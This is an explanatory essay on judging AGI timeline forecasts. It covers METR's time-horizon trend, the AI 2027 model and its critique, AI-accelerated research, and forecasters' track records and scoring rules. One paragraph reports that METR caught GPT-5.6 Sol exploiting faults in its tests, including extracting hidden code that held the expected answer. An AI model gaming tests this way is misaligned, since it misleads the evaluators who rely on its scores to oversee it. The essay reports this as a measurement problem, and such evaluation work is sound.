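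METR found that an exponential fitted its early data much better than a straight line did, and saw no sign of growth slowing. However, a curve that will flatten out later looks much like an exponential at the start, so a forecaster needs to explain what has been pushing the trend up and whether it can go on. One cause is the computing power companies use to train their leading models, which has grown more than fourfold a year. Five more years at that rate would multiply it by about a thousand. Better chips would provide some of that increase, but companies would have to find the money for the rest.

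### How good the measurements are

METR's tasks hardly reach the lengths that matter most for the extrapolation. METR (2026) noted in March that none of its roughly 230 tasks is longer than 30 hours. Only 31 take eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those and used estimates for the rest. It warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so nobody has yet tested whether the curve holds at 167 hours.

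The human times are noisy too. A METR researcher calculated that 80% of single attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of four. METR probably overestimated the lengths of the longest tasks most, which makes the best models look better than they are. Correcting for this might lower those models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the researcher couldn't rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

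A few tasks can also greatly change a model's measured horizon. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours on the full set of tasks but only about 7 on METR's private tasks. The difference came mostly from its success on a handful of public tasks about making AI programs perform better. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR thinks the successes were probably genuine.

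Equal multiples of task length may also not be equal increases in difficulty. In October 2026, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian, in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated from the data how difficulty for AI grows with the time a task takes humans, where METR had assumed a straight line on a logarithmic scale. They found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. This makes progress look faster than it was around 2023 and 2024, when models' horizons were moving through the 2-to-30-minute range. Above 30 minutes the relationship is close to METR's straight line, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

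The largest disagreement about a single model came from how to count cheating. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and caught it exploiting faults in the tests more often than any other public model it had run with the same software. In one task the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. If METR counts these attempts as failures, the 50% horizon is about 11 hours. If it excludes them, the horizon is 71 hours, and if it counts them as successes, more than 270. METR considers none of these figures robust. At the fast rate, the horizon would reach a working month in 16 months by the first count and in five by the second, and by the third it already has.

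### Reliability, messy work and other subjects

An AI that matches top experts has to be dependable, and horizons at high success rates are much shorter and much harder to estimate than at 50%. If an AI with a 16-hour horizon were equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, it would complete tasks of about 14 minutes with 99% success. METR's curve, drawn through 16 hours at 50% and 3.1 hours at 80%, gives about 4 minutes. Pranay Mahendrakar argues more generally, in a preprint cited in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), that the assumed pattern of failure barely affects the 50% trend but affects every forecast at high reliability.

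The choice of success rate can also change how fast AI seems to be improving. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists figures from METR's data for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which were released about three months apart. The 50% horizon rose from 4.9 hours to 12, while the 80% horizon rose only from 49 minutes to 70. Some of that difference arises because a few failures on very easy tasks can flatten METR's curve. When METR's researcher counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, Opus 4.6's 80% horizon nearly doubled, while its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

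METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs because they have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and don't involve colleagues or changes of plan. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks for messiness and found that AI did worse on the messier ones, though it had improved just as fast on them. They also gave contractors some real jobs from METR's own software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers, and AI performed about as well as you would expect from the contractors' times. A month of work for a newcomer may therefore be one to four days' work for someone who knows the project.

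The step from software to every cognitive task is even bigger. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other work, including self-driving and operating a computer. Horizons were also growing exponentially in these areas, but from very different levels. In a January summary of the results, METR (2026) reported that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. In one set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no link between a job's price and how often AI could do it, though price should roughly track the hours involved.

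Each of these doubts pushes the date back by a different amount, and converting the doubt into a number of doublings gives the size of the delay. The table takes each correction at face value and applies it to the extrapolation to 167 hours at 50% success.

| Reason for doubt | Horizon becomes | Delay if it doubles every 4 months | Delay if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the human times | 30% shorter | 2 months | 4 months |
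| Private tasks only (Opus 4.6) | 40% shorter | 3 months | 5 months |
| 80% success instead of 50% | 5 times shorter | 9 months | 17 months |
| Comparison with people who know the project | 5 to 18 times shorter | 9 to 17 months | 16 to 29 months |
| Operating a computer by sight | 40 to 100 times shorter | 21 to 27 months | 37 to 47 months |

The date depends heavily on the type of work considered and only slightly on the disputed points in METR's statistics. If AI's time horizon in some cognitive work is 100 times shorter than in software, it reaches one month around autumn 2029 at the fast rate and in early 2032 at the slow rate, which is just too late for the invented forecast. The gap may have narrowed since METR measured it in 2025, but a forecaster still has to check such work, because the claim covers virtually every cognitive task and so depends on those where AI is furthest behind.

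If the trend holds, it is good evidence that AI will do long, well-specified software projects before 2031, and weaker evidence that it will match top experts at everything. Many sceptics expect AI to do the software projects but not to match the experts. Suppose a reader thinks a trend this steep would appear 90% of the time if AGI were coming by the end of 2031, and 45% of the time if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is 2, which raises a 20% probability of AGI by that date to 33%.

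### What a published model adds

Some forecasters go beyond extrapolating a trend and publish a model that calculates a date from their assumptions. The best known accompanied the *AI 2027* scenario. It used two methods to forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that does the work of the best programmers faster and more cheaply. The first extended METR's time-horizon trend to the level such a coder would need. The second estimated when AI would reach the top score on a set of AI research tasks called RE-Bench, then added time for the remaining gaps between that benchmark and real work. Both methods also assumed that AI would speed up research along the way.

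The forecast date depended heavily on whether the horizon grows superexponentially, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before. The argument is that an AGI could in principle handle tasks of any length, so at some point the horizon must rise sharply. Eli Lifland, who led the forecast, gave superexponential growth a 45% chance in the original model.

Small changes to this assumption have large effects. Take ten doublings, the first of which lasts four months:

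| Each doubling takes | Ten doublings take |
|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 26 months |
| the same time | 40 months |
| 10% more time than the last | 64 months |

If the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into 40 months, because 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 and so on adds up to 40. The horizon would become infinite after 40 months whether it started at one second or at 16 hours, so today's measurements barely matter in this version.

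In 2025 a writer known as titotal published a long critique. He complained that the data did not support superexponential growth, let alone the model's particular curve, and that quite different curves fitted the same few points. He also found that the team had ignored its fitted curve and used its own guesses for when AI would reach the top RE-Bench score, and that a graph it had circulated did not represent the model's typical output.

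Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed to correct the graph, dropped one of their arguments for superexponential growth, and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They defended their RE-Bench guesses by arguing that the fitted curve could level off at half the score known solutions had already reached. They also kept superexponential growth because, they said, going from 100 years to 1,000 is surely easier than going from one day to ten. They added that even without it, the model gave more than a 10% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027.

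Lifland first wrote that the critique wouldn't move the team's overall median much, then edited the reply to say that it plausibly would. An updated model already had medians of 2029 and 2030, while still giving a probability of roughly 25% to 40% by the end of 2027. The group has since built a successor, the AI Futures model, but it has the same problem. METR pointed out in January that changing one setting, which controls how quickly the doublings get easier or harder, can move the forecast date for the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data to choose between its values.

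Lifland's main defence was that theirs was the least bad model available and that critics should try to do better. This is a good reason to publish the model, but the best available model may still be too inaccurate to believe. One of titotal's readers complained that the team seemed to have tuned the settings to fit what it already believed. Another replied that those beliefs never came from the model, which served mainly to check that they didn't require a wild break with existing trends. If that is right, the model adds only a little to the forecasters' own judgement, and a reader who has already counted that judgement shouldn't count the model's date as separate evidence.

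Publishing the model was still useful because its assumptions were public, so a stranger could find the errors, and anyone who doubted the 45% could try 5% and see how the forecast changed. Readers can't do this when a forecaster gives only a date. Kokotajlo moved his own date later, to 2028, partly because of this work. In February 2026, a METR researcher published a simplified version of the later model (METR, 2026), which makes it easier to see which assumptions most affect the forecast.

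### AI that speeds up AI research

Lifland and colleagues' forecast for 2027, like most forecasts with the earliest dates, relies on AI speeding up AI research. If this is happening, extrapolating a trend from past years will underestimate progress over the next few.

The first evidence people offer is often the share of a company's code that AI writes. That share measures how widely AI is used, and it can rise to nearly 100% without research going much faster. Suppose programming takes up half of a research team's time and AI makes it ten times faster. The other half takes as long as before, so the work takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original time, and the team is only about 1.8 times as fast. Even if programming took no time at all, the team would be only twice as fast.

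Researchers' own estimates of how much faster AI makes them are also unreliable. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 real tasks on software they knew well, with AI allowed on a randomly chosen half. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved enormously since, so the trial is weak evidence of the speed-up in late 2026, but it shows why a forecaster should have timings as well as impressions.

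Longer time horizons don't translate directly into faster research. METR's January note explains that doubling the horizon doesn't double the share of work that AI takes over. People may have to step in half as often, but each failure will probably be more complicated and take longer to sort out. Calculating the speed-up would require records of how long researchers spend writing instructions, waiting, checking results and working by hand.

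METR, an outside evaluator, assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and concluded that the model would not allow fully automated AI research. It also concluded that the model didn't reach the "critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. One way for a model to reach that level is to make a generation's worth of progress take a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to keep this up for several months. METR's evaluation was not fully independent. Its own measurement of the model had failed, so it relied partly on scores that OpenAI supplied, and OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions after that review.

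If AI eventually does most of the research, whether progress accelerates will depend on how fast research gets harder. Suppose AI has just doubled in ability over 12 months, and each doubling also doubles the amount of research AI can do in a given time. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, the next will take 12 × 1.5/2 = 9 months and the one after that just under 7, so progress will keep accelerating. If each needs 2.5 times as much, the next will take 15 months and the one after that nearly 19, so progress will slow even though AI is doing all the work.

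Past data don't easily show how much harder each advance is than the last, because researchers, computing power and ideas all grew together. Computing power is a separate obstacle, since a company that doubles its AI workforce overnight still has the same number of chips for experiments. A forecaster who expects a runaway loop should therefore estimate how quickly advances get harder and explain how experiments will keep up.

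### Abilities that AI still lacks

Sceptics often accept the trends but argue that AI lacks something essential. Sutskever argues that AI learns far less efficiently than people do. LeCun thinks that systems trained mainly on text don't form a good enough picture of the physical world to plan in it. Hassabis, who expects AGI much sooner than LeCun does, has said that AI lacks long-term planning and continual learning, which is the ability to keep learning from its work after training.

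In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published in March 2025, 76% of 475 respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. The question gave no date, so the result doesn't show that 76% think AGI is far away, although people often cite it that way. A respondent could consistently answer "very unlikely" and expect a new approach to succeed by 2031. It was also unclear which approaches counted as current, because companies had only recently begun to train models to reason by rewarding them for correct answers. The survey is good evidence against forecasts that rely only on larger models, but weak evidence about forecasts that expect new methods.

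Claims about missing abilities have a mixed record. In 2022 LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn that an object on a table moves when the table is pushed, because he believed no text explains this. Within a year, GPT-4 answered the question correctly. GPT-4 did only slightly better than guessing on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions written to require a doctorate in the subject, but by late 2024 OpenAI's o1 was about as accurate as people with doctorates.

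Kwa and colleagues examined why AI systems failed METR's tasks. In 12 of its 31 failures, an early version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work, while o1 did this in only 2 of its 32. But o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The tasks that o1 failed were harder, so it hadn't necessarily got worse at persisting, but reducing the repetition had made giving up early a more visible problem.

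These examples don't show that every gap will close, because people retell the predictions that turned out wrong, such as Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power as "moonshine". AI may also pass a test without having the ability the test was supposed to require. When researchers proposed Winograd schemas as a test of common sense, they didn't expect a program could do well on them and still make silly mistakes elsewhere.

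Learning on the job is a harder gap to judge. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) explains that the usual benchmarks score each task separately, so they can't show whether doing one task made an AI better at the next. A rising time horizon is therefore no evidence that AI is learning from experience. One test would be to give an AI fifty related jobs at the same company, then compare its work on the fiftieth with that of a fresh copy. If the experienced copy does no better, the sceptics have a point that software benchmark results can't rebut.

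AI might get by without an ability it lacks. A system that can't remember last week could read detailed notes about it. People do the same when they take over a project from a colleague, though they usually miss some of what the colleague knew. Sceptics of the forecast should explain why such workarounds won't be enough, and its supporters should show that they work in a real office.

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) offers the sceptics some support on long tasks. In its experiments, the best models beat smaller ones on tasks of moderate length, but the difference often disappeared once tasks became long enough for all the models to fail. The paper concludes that larger models or longer training examples are unlikely to fix the underlying causes. This fits the AAAI result but has the same limitation. Companies also change how they train AI, so they might still find another way if scale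 alone failed.

A missing ability should carry some weight even if earlier ones appeared quickly. The invented forecaster gave AI a 70% chance of learning on the job by 2031. If a doubter can show that the best current methods have made no progress on this for three years, they have a good reason to say 40% instead, which lowers the overall forecast from 49% to 28%.

### What each side should expect by the end of 2027

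Most of these arguments concern 2031 or later, so they can't be tested soon. Yudkowsky asked the panel of sceptics what AI couldn't do within two years, which gave answers that could be checked much earlier. The panellist who chose Winograd schemas seems to have been narrowly right, since language models passed 90% on the best-known set in 2019, within about a year of the deadline.

Yudkowsky took the panel's silence to mean that the sceptics had no worked-out view of how AI would progress, which is a little unfair. Someone can be sure that a house won't be finished this year without knowing which room the builders will do next. But a sceptic who says AGI is fifty years away should be able to name something fairly modest that AI won't be able to do by the end of 2027, and the more modest it is, the more we learn if AI does it.

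People who expect near-term AGI should also say what we must see by the end of next year if they are right. The trend in METR's time horizon suggests an answer. Starting from 16 hours in spring 2026, the horizon would reach about 510 hours by the end of 2027 if it doubles every four months, or about 115 hours if it doubles every seven. METR's present tasks can't measure either, so the forecaster would have to say now which projects should count and who will judge them.

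A good prediction is also one that the two sides disagree about. Naam and other critics already expect AI to keep improving on benchmarks, so another record score would do little to settle the disagreement. The invented forecaster does better by predicting that AI will complete half of a set of 100-hour projects inside ordinary companies, including the meetings and changes of plan. Suppose the chance of this is 80% if AGI is coming by 2031 and 40% if it isn't. A reader who starts with a 20% estimate for AGI by 2031 would then raise it to 33% if the prediction came true and lower it to about 8% if it didn't.

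Missing the target would lower the reader's odds by a factor of three, while hitting it would raise them by only a factor of two, so the forecaster is taking a risk. A forecaster who can't name any result that would lower the estimate takes no such risk, and a reader should treat the date as an opinion.

### A checklist for the reasons

- How far does the forecast reach beyond the longest task that anybody has measured?
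- What date does the same trend give at 80% success, and in the kind of cognitive work where AI is furthest behind?
- What has been driving the trend, and who would pay for it to continue until 2031?
- In a published model, which single assumption moves the date most, and does any data support it?
- If AI is speeding up research, has anyone timed the whole job, including the checking and the experiments?
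- If an ability is missing, what test would show that AI had gained it, and has anyone run that test on this year's systems?
- Which result by the end of 2027 would make the forecaster, or the sceptic, change the date, and by how many years?

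## Checking whether the forecaster has been right before

A prediction for the end of 2027 takes a year to test, but many forecasters have made other predictions whose dates have passed, and a reader can check those now. This helps only if predicting the earlier outcomes takes the same skill as predicting AGI. Many of the best-known predicted dates for AGI come from people who build AI, and building a technology may not make someone good at predicting when it will arrive.

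### Skill at building and skill at dating

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgement often fails. Gary Klein, another psychologist, studied firefighters whose intuition was superb. They expected to disagree about when to trust an expert, but in their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they agreed on two conditions. The expert must work in a regular environment, where observable signs reliably predict what happens next, and must have had long practice there with quick, clear feedback.

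Experienced neonatal nurses meet both conditions, and some can recognize an infection in a baby before blood tests show it. AI researchers meet them for part of their work. When they predict which experiments will succeed, they find out within days or weeks whether they were right, and they may do this hundreds of times. But nobody who has forecast a date for AGI has yet learned how far off the forecast was.

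Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill "fractionated" expertise and think it is the norm. Weather forecasters, for example, predict temperature better than hail. Experts often can't tell where their own skill ends, so a forecaster's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. These findings concern intuition, so they count heavily against a date given without reasons, like Sutskever's, and less against one based on a trend that other people can check.

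Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines*, compares relying on AI researchers to forecast when AGI will arrive to relying on solar or oil companies to forecast carbon emissions and climate change. An oil company knows where it will drill next year, and an AI company knows what its unreleased models can do, so insiders probably have an advantage in forecasting a year or two ahead. Beyond that, the date depends more on investors, chip factories, governments and ideas nobody has had yet. Karnofsky says no job or credential makes someone an expert on the question, and the reports he relies on draw on neuroscience, economics and history as well as AI.

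### What Tetlock found about political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked some 280 economists, political scientists, journalists and intelligence analysts to forecast things such as elections, inflation and wars. They made about 28,000 predictions. Gardner and Tetlock (2011) report in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* that the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than a rule that always predicted more of the same. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock names overconfidence as his major finding.

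The better forecasters differed from the worse ones in how they thought, not in their qualifications or access to secret information. The worse group, whom Tetlock calls hedgehogs, applied one big idea to everything and often called events "certain" or "impossible". The better group, the foxes, drew on many sources and were happy to say "maybe". Foxes sometimes did slightly better than the rule of predicting more of the same. A reader can look for the same habits in someone forecasting AGI, but they are a weak substitute for a scored record of past forecasts.

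Kahneman and Klein took Tetlock's results to mean that long-term political forecasting is "simply impossible". Tetlock thinks this goes too far. Most of his original questions covered no more than five years, so they couldn't show whether anyone can forecast further ahead. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues went back to forecasts Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997, some of which covered 25 years. Specialists had beaten generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change.

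*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* reports that specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89 on the 25-year nuclear questions. The score is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a country that went nuclear than to one that didn't, and guessing would give 0.5. The specialists' lead was larger at 25 years than at five.

The task was fairly easy, since almost anyone would have ranked Pakistan above Iceland, and Tetlock and colleagues warn that their samples were small. Ranking countries is also easier than dating an event, because a forecaster could correctly rank Pakistan first and still get the date wrong by ten years. Still, the result is good evidence that knowledge of a subject can sometimes help with forecasts over long periods. The specialists qualified because they studied proliferation professionally. Their closest equivalent in AI is someone who studies how fast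 the technology advances, whether or not they also build it.

### The tournament of 2022

The best test of AI forecasts so far comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. Its 169 participants were either superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on short-term political and economic questions, or specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics. They answered 172 questions, argued over them, and could earn money for accuracy and for persuading one another.

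By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had an answer. The institute published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Four of these questions concerned AI's performance on tests, and AI did much better than either group had expected. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
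|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were less wrong about all four, but across all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. The four results are therefore not enough reason to trust AI experts over others about AI.

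The experts did worse on green technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Experts may have done better on AI partly because they expect technology in general to move fast, which happened to be right about AI and wrong about hydrogen. Four AI questions are too few to rule this out.

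Before these results came out, Narayanan and Kapoor gave superforecasters the benefit of the doubt in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, because past research had found that superforecasters outperform domain experts. In this tournament, superforecasters did no better than domain experts overall and did worse on AI.

Both groups were more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute says this was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Tetlock's political experts had also lost to a similar rule.

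The institute had also hoped to learn whose views on the distant future to believe. It compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of the risk that AI and other threats pose to humanity by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. The most accurate quarter were not consistently more or less worried than the rest.

One question due in 2030 asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this 1% and domain experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91. So if AGI hasn't appeared by 2030, we will learn very little about which group forecasts better.

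### Forecasts of AI in 2025

People who followed AI more closely, and forecast only a year ahead, did better. Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest, which publishes an AI newsletter, asked its readers to predict what would happen in 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, worked with the AI Digest and Kokotajlo's group to analyse the 421 responses. Most respondents were fairly junior, and half expected machines to be better and cheaper than people at every task by 2030.

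| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast for 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
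| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were nearly exact, but the FrontierMath forecast is less impressive because OpenAI's o3 model raised the score to 24% at about the time people were answering. Those who knew this had less of the increase left to predict.

Respondents expected too much progress on only one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions explained the shortfall. In February 2026, however, OpenAI reported that it had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59% had tests that rejected correct solutions. Errors like these can make a forecaster's record look worse than it is.

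The respondents' biggest error was on revenue. The $4.7 billion starting figure was partly out of date, and actual revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion, far below the actual result. The respondents were some of the people most bullish about AI, and they still underestimated how much customers would pay for it.

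### Three forecasts that ran early

Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, made a famous failed forecast about AI in 2016, when he told a conference that people should stop training radiologists. Data Skeptic quotes him as saying that "in five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists", and that "it might be ten years". He called this completely obvious. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that neither of the two AI pioneers on stage with Hinton objected.

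Hinton's five-year deadline for AI to replace radiologists passed in 2021, and hospitals still needed them. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had 400 radiologists by 2025, 55% more than in 2016. Hinton told the *New York Times* that May that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He thinks he was wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. The Decoder reports that he now says AI is making radiologists "a whole lot more efficient". The ten-year version of his prediction falls due in November 2026, according to the forum post *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, and nothing in the 2025 staffing figures suggested that it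 would come true.

Staff numbers don't fully test Hinton's prediction, because "do better than radiologists" could refer to accuracy at reading scans. Someone replying to the forum post points out that radiologists also perform scan-guided procedures, which are harder to automate. But Hinton's advice to stop training people only made sense if AI would take over the whole job.

In March 2025 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Council on Foreign Relations that within three to six months we would be in a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code". When the longer deadline passed in September, the share across the software industry was far below that. Amodei said in October that the prediction was already true inside Anthropic and at some other companies, which critics disputed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's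 merged code in May 2026. So eight months after the deadline, even Anthropic was claiming a slightly lower share for its own code than Amodei had predicted for the whole industry. But the same document puts Anthropic's share in the low single digits before February 2025, so a prediction of little change at the company would have been much further off.

The third forecast is the scenario *AI 2027*. In early 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues graded its predictions for 2025. They estimated, very roughly, that the things they could measure had advanced at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so that a year of progress in the scenario would take about 18 months. They judged most of the less measurable predictions to be on schedule. The team graded its own forecast, but it had published enough dated numbers for others to repeat the grading.

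### Errors in both directions

These errors don't deserve equal weight. People retell Hinton's and Amodei's predictions, like Simon's and Minsky's before them, because they failed. The organisers of the tournament and the survey chose their questions before anyone knew the answers, so those results are a fairer sample. In that sample, most of the wrong forecasts about AI were too low.

Forecasters sometimes expect too little from AI on tests and too much from it in ordinary work. Radiology and coding fit this pattern, but revenue and the respondents' forecasts about dangerous uses don't. The respondents gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help someone make biological or similar weapons from "medium" to "high", and OpenAI did raise it.

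A reader therefore can't correct an AGI forecast by adding or subtracting a standard number of years. Misses in both directions are a reason to spread the probability more widely, which affects late and early forecasts differently. Suppose a sceptic expects AGI in 24 years, with an 80% interval from 8 to 72 years. On a lognormal curve, AGI then has about a 3% chance of arriving in the next five years. If the sceptic keeps the same median but widens the interval to between 4 and 144 years, the chance rises to 13%.

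The invented forecaster's median is 2031, about five years away. Widening the curve around that median leaves the probability of AGI by 2031 at 50%, but it should give more probability to 2027 and much more to the 2040s and later.

### How to score a record

The Brier score, one of two scoring rules in common use, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Somebody who always says 50% gets 0.25 on every question. The domain experts gave Olympiad gold an 8.6% chance, which scores (1 − 0.086)², or 0.84. The superforecasters gave it 2.3%, which scores 0.95. Both scores are terrible, and there is little difference between them.

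The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and scores closer to zero are better. On the same question, the experts' 8.6% scores −2.45 and the superforecasters' 2.3% scores −3.77. The difference of 1.32 is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, 8.6/2.3, so the Olympiad result shifts the odds towards the experts by a factor of about 3.7. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens scores negative infinity, which no later forecasts can offset.

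Multiplying the ratios for all four AI questions in the tournament gives 65 to 1 in favour of the experts. That would be strong evidence if the questions were independent. But AI systems generally improved faster than expected, which raised all four results, so the four questions together may provide little more evidence than one.

Anyone scoring a forecaster should use all of their dated predictions, including the dull ones, and compare them with someone else's answers to the same questions. Without a comparison, a forecaster can get an excellent score by giving a 2% chance to many events that rarely happen. If a forecaster keeps moving a date, the first one should count. Hinton said in 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away and gave the same range in 2024 and 2025, so his forecast, read literally, slipped by a year each year.

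Many public forecasts have no probability attached. Amodei said "I think" when he forecast that AI would write 90% of code. His Brier score for that miss is 0.49 if he meant a 70% probability and 0.81 if he meant 90%. Readers have to guess which he meant, and they can't show that a forecaster who never gives probabilities is badly calibrated.

### Why a record can't expose exaggerated tiny risks

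Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no track record can show whether someone is good at estimating the risk of human extinction from AI. One of their reasons is mathematical. They imagine two forecasters answering questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The first always gives the true probability. The second does too, unless it is below 1%, in which case they say 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance.

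The second forecaster exaggerates some risks by a factor of 10,000, but this affects only about one question in a hundred, and the difference in score on those questions is tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take on the order of a hundred million questions to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would come out ahead on the logarithmic score, and about a trillion on the Brier score.

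The argument is sound, but it depends on the probabilities being tiny. A few events can be enough to distinguish somebody who says 50% from somebody who says 10%. Suppose two people forecast six independent events, one giving each event 50% and the other 10%, and the true chances are 50%. Each event that happens favours the first person by 50/10, or 5 to 1. Each event that doesn't happen favours the second by 90/50, or 1.8 to 1. If three of the six happen, the record favours the first person by 5³/1.8³, or about 21 to 1.

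| Events that happen, out of six | Chance of this | What the record favours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 10%, by 34 to 1 |
| One | 9% | 10%, by 4 to 1 |
| Two | 23% | 50%, by 2 to 1 |
| Three | 31% | 50%, by 21 to 1 |
| Four or more | 34% | 50%, by at least 190 to 1 |

Six questions favour the better forecaster by 20 to 1 or more about two times in three, and favour the worse one about one time in nine. But if one forecaster says 1%, the other says 0.1% and the truth is 1%, it typically takes about 200 questions to reach 20 to 1. The objection therefore still applies to anyone who claims to know that the chance of AGI by 2031 is 0.1% rather than 1%.

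Six independent questions are hard to find. If the answers have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, six questions provide roughly as much evidence as just under two independent ones, and the typical ratio drops from 21 to between 2 and 3. Six benchmarks for language models would have this problem. A better set might include one benchmark, AI companies' revenue, the supply of chips, driverless taxis, robots in warehouses, and the share of some office job that AI does without help.

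### From benchmarks to AGI

Even a forecaster with a long record of independent successes might have been predicting the wrong thing. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that skill at predicting when AI will reach some milestones is evidence of skill at predicting when it will reach others, but they worry that some milestones mean little. On the forecasting site Metaculus, over 1,300 people together gave a 96% chance to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with that estimate because the question defines parity by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. But they don't think passing such exams shows that AI can replace workers.

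The 2025 survey suggests that accuracy on benchmark forecasts isn't yet a good guide to whose AGI date to believe. Respondents who expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. The second group's very slight advantage could easily be chance. Epoch AI points out that Lifland and Erdil differ by many years over AGI largely because they disagree about what benchmark scores mean. If two people expect the same scores, the results can't show which of them is right about AGI. Epoch AI also quotes Patel's summary that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. The revenue figures are evidence against the claim about usefulness.

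A reader checking the hypothetical forecaster's record should therefore look first for past predictions about whole jobs and long projects, and treat benchmark predictions as weaker evidence. The reader in the earlier example had no record to check, and raised their estimate from 10% to 25% because of a well-informed forecaster's prediction.

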